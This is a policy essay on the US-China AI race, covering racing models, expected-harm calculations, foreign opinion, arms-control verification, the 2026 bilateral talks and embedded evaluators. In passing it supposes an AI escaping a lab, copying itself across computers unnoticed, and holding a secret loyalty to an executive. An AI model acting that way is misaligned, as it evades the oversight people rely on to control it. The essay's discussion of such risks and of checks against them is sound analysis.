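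Competition could lead governments to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of this at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of their AI. If two countries each ran one project with an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one loss of control would be 19%. With five such projects, it would be 41%.

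A superintelligent system that escaped from an American laboratory could be as dangerous to people in Shanghai as to people in Chicago, and neither government would gain if the other lost control. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding shared dangers to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Rendall and colleagues think governments could share some safety methods even without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

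### Safety practice in the two countries

Anthropic argues that a close race would make both countries less careful. Companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It says Chinese laboratories are already less careful. By its count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

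Anthropic also cites the American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with malicious requests far more often than American models did. A later independent assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was much less likely than leading American models to refuse requests related to such weapons. Chinese laboratories also often publish their models' weights, which lets users remove any safeguards.

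These figures are good evidence that some Chinese models have been easier to misuse. They are much weaker evidence about loss of control, because a model that refuses to help a terrorist might still pursue aims its developers didn't intend. A laboratory may also run tests without publishing them. And the figures are from 2025 and early 2026, so they may not describe the newest Chinese models.

American companies test and publish more than Chinese ones, but they have also loosened their safety commitments. In 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train an AI system unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. The most serious incidents that summer involved American models. Being ahead of China has not been enough to make American companies safe. That doesn't mean they are less careful than Chinese companies, since they have the most capable models and publish more about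 what goes wrong.

### Whether a lead makes developers more careful

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would help with safety, because the United States could use some of that time for extra safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives this argument some theoretical support. In the paper's model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The winner's level of safety, from 0 to 1, is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

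The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team dislikes a rival winning safely. At 0, the team would be as happy with a rival's victory as with its own, and at 1 it would consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know how capable the others are, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. If it were any more careful, the second team would take greater risks to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise the safety level to 0.4. A policy that increased the American lead while making each country more afraid of the other's victory might therefore not improve safety.

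In another version of the model, where each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race more dangerous at low capability but safer at higher capability. Jeffrey Ding quotes this finding in ChinAI and is not convinced that a large American lead would necessarily be safer. He also says that tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, although he accepts that the controls might be worth it.

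A lead over China also doesn't give any American company a lead over its American rivals. If OpenAI and Anthropic were a few weeks apart, neither could safely pause for six months, even if both were two years ahead of every Chinese laboratory. To use the lead for safety, they would have to slow down together, or the government would have to make them. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the aims its makers intended.

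Caution may also help a country compete. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes AI competition as partly a marathon, in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. On that view, a country that managed these risks well could gain on a faster but more careless rival. This is a good reason for caution with ordinary AI systems, but it would be less persuasive to a government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the whole competition.

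### Whether the Party would stop a dangerous system sooner

The Chinese Communist Party's fear of losing power could make it quicker to stop a dangerous AI. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, discussed this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2025. He pointed to a Davos speech in which Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said China should not go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes were. Shih thinks the Party worries that someone, inside or outside China, could use AI to take power from it. He expects it to put people in government agencies and companies who can stop AI systems if necessary. He is nearly certain that DeepSeek already has a person or team that can do this, because every major Chinese internet company does.

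But when Patel asked what would make them act, Shih's first example was AI-generated material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, that spread faster than censors could remove it. An official looking for forbidden content might miss an AI system that copied itself to other computers without ever mentioning politics. Officials may also be afraid to report bad news. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19.

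The US government can also stop an AI system quickly, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. But Anthropic had already released those models, and outside researchers had found the problem. A more dangerous system might cause trouble inside a laboratory before its release, when only the company's employees could see the problem. American employees can warn the public more safely than Chinese ones, though they may risk their jobs. If Shih is right, a Chinese laboratory would already have someone present with the power to shut the system down, but that person would have to recognise the danger and be willing to report it.

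## Judging both dangers without trusting either government

People comparing the two dangers usually ask which government is worse. Even a confident answer doesn't tell them what to do, because someone who thinks China is twice as dangerous as the United States still has to know how likely America is to win a race and what could go wrong along the way. A more useful procedure has five steps:

1. Name the capability. "AI dominance" can mean anything from selling the most chatbots to being able to disarm a nuclear rival.
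2. Ask what the country that had it could do if nobody stopped it.
3. Ask which constraints would remain, at home and abroad.
4. Give a range for the chance that the country would abuse it.
5. Compare the result with the realistic alternatives, which have dangers of their own.

Anyone who gives the two countries different ranges needs a reason that survives the reversal test.

If one government had a model that could break into most foreign computer networks, and kept it to itself for a year, it could read other countries' messages or shut down their power stations. But a nuclear-armed victim could still retaliate, and every victim would gradually repair its software. Someone might think either government would almost certainly use the model for spying, but put the chance that it would shut down a foreign power grid in peacetime at only 2 to 10%.

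A government with a decisive strategic advantage lasting for decades could overthrow other governments as well as spy on them, and no foreign country could retaliate. Elections and courts might still restrain an American president, but little could restrain the Chinese Communist Party. The chance of serious and lasting abuse might be 40 to 80% for China and 10 to 50% for the United States. These ranges are invented, and they are wide because no government has ever had that much power.

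### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Serious and lasting abuse of a decisive advantage counts as 100 units of harm, and a war between the two countries counts as 200. At the midpoints of the two ranges, the expected harm from abuse is 60 under Chinese dominance and 30 under American dominance.

The main alternative to dominance is a balance, in which neither country gains a decisive advantage. If a balance has a 0.2 chance of ending in war, its expected harm is 0.2 × 200 = 40, which makes it worse than American dominance but better than Chinese dominance.

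The United States can try for dominance but can't guarantee it, so the case for racing has to account for the chance of losing. If the United States would win four times in five, the expected danger of a race is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36. That is slightly better than 40, provided nothing else goes wrong.

A race could also cause a catastrophe, through a preventive attack or a loss of control. If the chance of a catastrophe is x and its harm is 200, the expected harm of the race is (1 − x) × 36 + 200x, or 36 + 164x. This is less than 40 only if x is below 4/164, or about 2.4%. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, the expected harm would be about 52.

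The threshold depends heavily on how dangerous a balance is.

| Cost of a balance | What could produce that cost | Racing is better if the chance of catastrophe is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | A 10% chance of war | Racing is never better |
| 40 | A 20% chance of war | 2.4% |
| 60 | A 20% chance of war, and 25 units of repression at home if peace lasts | 15% |

Two people could therefore agree that China is twice as dangerous as the United States and still disagree about racing, because only one of them expects a balance of power to be peaceful.

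The ranges also show that whether racing is better than a balance depends on how bad American dominance would be, which people who think only about China rarely estimate. At the low ends, Chinese dominance does 40 units of harm and American dominance does 10, so a race does 16 before counting any catastrophe. That is better than a balance that does 40 if the chance of catastrophe is below 13%. At the high ends, the figures are 80 and 50, and a race does 56, so it is worse than the balance even with no chance of catastrophe. Chinese dominance is worse than American dominance by 30 units in both cases. Someone who agrees with Pettit that being at another's mercy is bad in itself would add to the harm of both kinds of dominance, which makes racing look worse.

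The expected harm from the race also depends on America's chance of winning, p. Before counting any catastrophe, it is 60 − 30p, which is below 40 only if p is greater than two-thirds.

Supporters of a race can fairly object that the example treats a balance as free of AI accidents. If a balance had a 5% chance of a catastrophe with a harm of 200, its expected harm would be 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 200 = 48. Racing would then be better if its own chance of catastrophe were below 7.3%, which is about 2.3 percentage points above the risk under a balance. Nobody has evidence good enough to tell a 5% risk from a 7% one, so the evidence doesn't justify being sure either way.

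### The view from other countries

Someone in Chicago might find harms of 60 and 30 about right, but people elsewhere have different reasons to fear the two powers. Recent surveys give some idea of how much those reasons differ.

*China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings* (Ray, Vigers and Ritter, 2026) reports Gallup surveys from more than 130 countries in 2025. Median approval was 36% for China's leadership and 31% for America's. In 45% of countries, more people disapproved than approved of each leadership. Most countries didn't lean strongly towards either power.

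Foreign opinion roughly matches the two countries' records. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) reports surveys from 36 countries, conducted between February and May 2026, with most interviews probably taking place after the Iran war began. People viewed the United States more favourably than China in only six countries, including India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea. In 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75% said the United States interferes in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 45% for China. But overall, more people thought the American government respects its own people's freedoms than thought the Chinese government does.

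These surveys measure trust in governments that other countries can still resist, so they are weak evidence of how either government would behave if nobody could resist it. Opinions also change much faster than a decisive advantage would. According to Pew Research Center, 57% of Canadians had a favourable view of the United States in 2023 and 33% do now, while favourable views of China rose from 14% to 44%. A Canadian who had welcomed American dominance in 2023 might well regret it three years later, when it would be too late to object.

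Still, the surveys are a reasonable guide to how the example might look from other countries. Similar shares of Brazilians call the United States and China reliable partners, so a Brazilian might put the harm of dominance at 45 for both. A war in the Pacific would hurt Brazil less than the two countries fighting it, so suppose its harm is 100. A balance with a 0.2 chance of war then has an expected harm of 20, while the harm of a race is at least 45 whoever wins. This Brazilian would therefore prefer that neither country win, and has no reason to favor one over the other.

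In the Philippines, 81% of people call the United States a reliable partner and 42% say the same of China. A Filipino might put the harm at 90 under Chinese dominance and 20 under American dominance. A war would probably be fought nearby, so they might put the harm from a war, or any other catastrophe, at 300. The expected harm is then 60 under a balance and 34 + 266x under a race, where x is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. The race is less harmful if that chance is below about 10%. The Filipino has better reasons than the Brazilian to want an American victory, but would also suffer more if the attempt started a war.

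American and Chinese officials both claim that their own country's lead would be good for the world. To convince Brazilians, they will need to show more than that the other country's lead would be worse.

### Keeping a lead without seeking dominance

Some arrangements might limit both dangers without requiring anyone to trust Washington or Beijing. The one closest to current American policy is for the United States to stay ahead but stop short of a decisive advantage. China would keep its nuclear deterrent, and American companies could use some of their lead for safety work.

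In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the US lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

China could undermine this arrangement by smuggling chips or stealing an American model. The American lead would then shrink, perhaps to nothing. That would be bad for the United States, but it would leave the two countries roughly equal, so neither could dominate the other.

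It would be worse if the United States cheated. An American government could claim to want only a one-year lead, then use that year to secretly pursue a decisive advantage. China might find out too late to respond, and Brazil could do nothing even if it found out in time. Maintaining a lead therefore requires a great deal of trust in every future American president, though little in China.

### Rough parity

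If the two countries had about equally good AI, neither would need to trust the other's promises. Other countries could also buy AI from either, so neither could easily make demands of them. The present situation is fairly close to this, since American models lead by less than a year and both countries can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Cheating under parity would mean secretly trying to gain a decisive advantage. If the other country noticed early, it could speed up its own work, but if it noticed late, it would need a nuclear arsenal that could survive whatever the new AI could do. Better protection for nuclear forces would therefore make parity safer, and each country can improve its own without the other's consent.

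Parity has two serious weaknesses. Companies in a close contest have less time for safety, and two equal powers can each go on repressing their own people. Parity might also be hard to maintain. If recursive self-improvement turned a lead of a few weeks into a lead of years, parity could end before either government noticed.

### Limits that both countries accept

An agreement to limit AI development could reduce both the danger of dominance and the danger of an accident. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) point out in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that by the autumn of 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower progress. But Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither the United States nor China was ready to slow down, though the two countries had plenty to discuss.

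Salib and Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. This is a problem for Amodei's plan, which ends with global coordination, because he also promises that pacing would not sacrifice America's lead.

Beijing might object to an equal slowdown because it would lengthen the American lead. Suppose American models are six months ahead and both countries agree to halve their speed. China would then need twelve months instead of six to reach the current American level. If the two countries instead agreed on a ceiling for their models, the Americans would reach it first and wait, and the lead would disappear when the Chinese arrived some months later. Washington is likely to prefer the slowdown and Beijing the ceiling.

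Salib and Goldstein want the United States to use the threat of "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The most obvious way to slow a rival's progress is to tighten chip controls. The threat might work because China would have to compare a deal with falling further behind, rather than with the present gap. But China could respond by withholding rare earths, as it did in 2025, or by starting the crash programme that the deal was meant to prevent. Beijing would also need to believe that the United States would lift the pressure once China complied. A ceiling that both countries raised together in steps would give each something to lose by breaking the deal.

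### Catching a cheat

Governments that distrust each other can rely on an agreement only as far as they can verify it. Advanced chips are fairly easy to track because few factories make them and large data centres use enormous amounts of electricity. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally record part of the model they were training. Inspectors could compare those records with what the owner had declared to work out whether anyone had run a forbidden project.

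Governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty banning certain missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what left it, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. AI is harder to inspect because a missile is hard to mistake for anything else, while the same data centre can run a chatbot or train an AI weapon. Better algorithms can also make a small, legal stock of chips as useful as a large one. And inspectors with enough access to verify compliance might be able to steal the model.

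The speed of AI progress matters as much as the quality of the inspections. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret project. If the project needs twelve months to produce a decisive advantage, they have a 93% chance of finding it in time (1 − 0.8¹²). If it needs only three months, the chance falls to 49%. The other country also needs time to react. If it needs four months to restart its own work, inspectors must discover a twelve-month project within the first eight months, which they have an 83% chance of doing.

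Governments can be slow to discover that a country is cheating on an arms control treaty, and slow to act once they know. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned its true size mainly from defectors, after 1989. Cheating on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty came to light sooner, but the United States did not withdraw until 2019, five years after it publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty.

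Neither violation let Moscow dominate anyone, because the United States still had its nuclear weapons. Violating an AI agreement might have worse consequences. Setting the ceiling well below the point at which a decisive advantage seemed possible would be safer, because a country that cheated would still be far from that point when inspectors caught it. Both countries would also need to keep the ability to resume work quickly, which would make the agreement less effective at slowing AI but much less dangerous to sign.

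### What the 2026 talks produced

The official talks are nowhere near this kind of agreement. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to a new round of AI safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that Washington could use the talks to learn about China's progress and weaknesses. China presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States, so both have a reason to attend even if neither trusts the other.

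Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the dialogue took place in September, as part of trade negotiations in the United States. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington within days. During the visit, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, though Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs.

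The two governments even used different names for the dialogue. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI throughout.

More seriously, neither government explained which incidents it would have to report. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that the two sides still had to define a major risk, set a deadline for reporting one, and decide what would happen to a country that failed to report. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public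 statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", AsiaOne reported. This would go further than the 2024 Biden-Xi agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

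The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for both countries to keep AI under human control but doesn't mention an agreement about military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. Without those details, a general could arguably keep the pledge while approving a thousand AI-chosen targets with one click.

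The two presidents also disagreed about wider rules. Trump told the Shenzhen gathering that the United States opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China wants the United Nations to have the central role, Xinhua reported. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

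It is unclear whether the formal dialogue planned for November took place. In an essay in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described it as scheduled for that month. He argued that the next topic should be what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither government seems to have published any results. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

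The talks have therefore produced a channel, a dialogue and a spoken pledge, but no limit on what either country may build. Either country could easily cheat on these arrangements, but that would do the other little harm. If China hid an incident, the United States would know no more than it does now. A false report would be more harmful, since it might lead the other country to look for the wrong problem. If either country let AI launch an attack by itself, others might never find out, because the decision would leave no trace outside that country's command system.

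Such modest commitments can still be useful. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. If an engineer in Shanghai found an escaped American AI system on a Chinese network, that habit would make it easier for the Chinese government to ask Washington about it before assuming an attack. But good relations between two leaders are a weak basis for longer-term commitments. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump's term ends in January 2029.

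### Checks at home

Each country could also limit what its own government and companies can do with AI. Amodei's plan, for example, would embed evaluators in AI companies. Staff from an outside organisation such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some large banks. He has committed Anthropic to the idea and wants governments to require it of the other leading companies.

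Evaluators who could see the training might also catch a model's secret loyalty to an executive or a president, which ordinary testing can miss. They would make it easier for each company to verify that its rivals were slowing down.

The bank comparison also suggests how the idea could fail. Federal Reserve supervisors had found problems at Silicon Valley Bank long before it collapsed in March 2023, but they did not force the bank to fix them in time. Evaluators who can only write reports could likewise find problems without getting them fixed. If the company could choose and dismiss them, they would also have a reason to keep it happy. Anthropic's commitment is a good sign, but a law that gave evaluators secure jobs and required them to report their findings to Congress would be better than any company's promise.

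A company could cheat by keeping its most worrying project in a building the evaluators never visited. Employees might reveal it, especially if the law protected them. A government could cheat by ordering the evaluators out on grounds of national security. Americans could challenge that order in court and in the press, as long as both still worked. In China, an evaluator would answer to the Party, so it could perhaps stop a company from misusing AI, but it could not stop Xi from doing so.

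The United States would lose little by adopting such checks even if China did not. Outside evaluators might delay a release by a few weeks. Requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders, or barring any single official from retraining it, need not make it less capable against a foreign enemy. Americans could therefore gain protection from their own government without waiting for China, though people abroad would gain much less.
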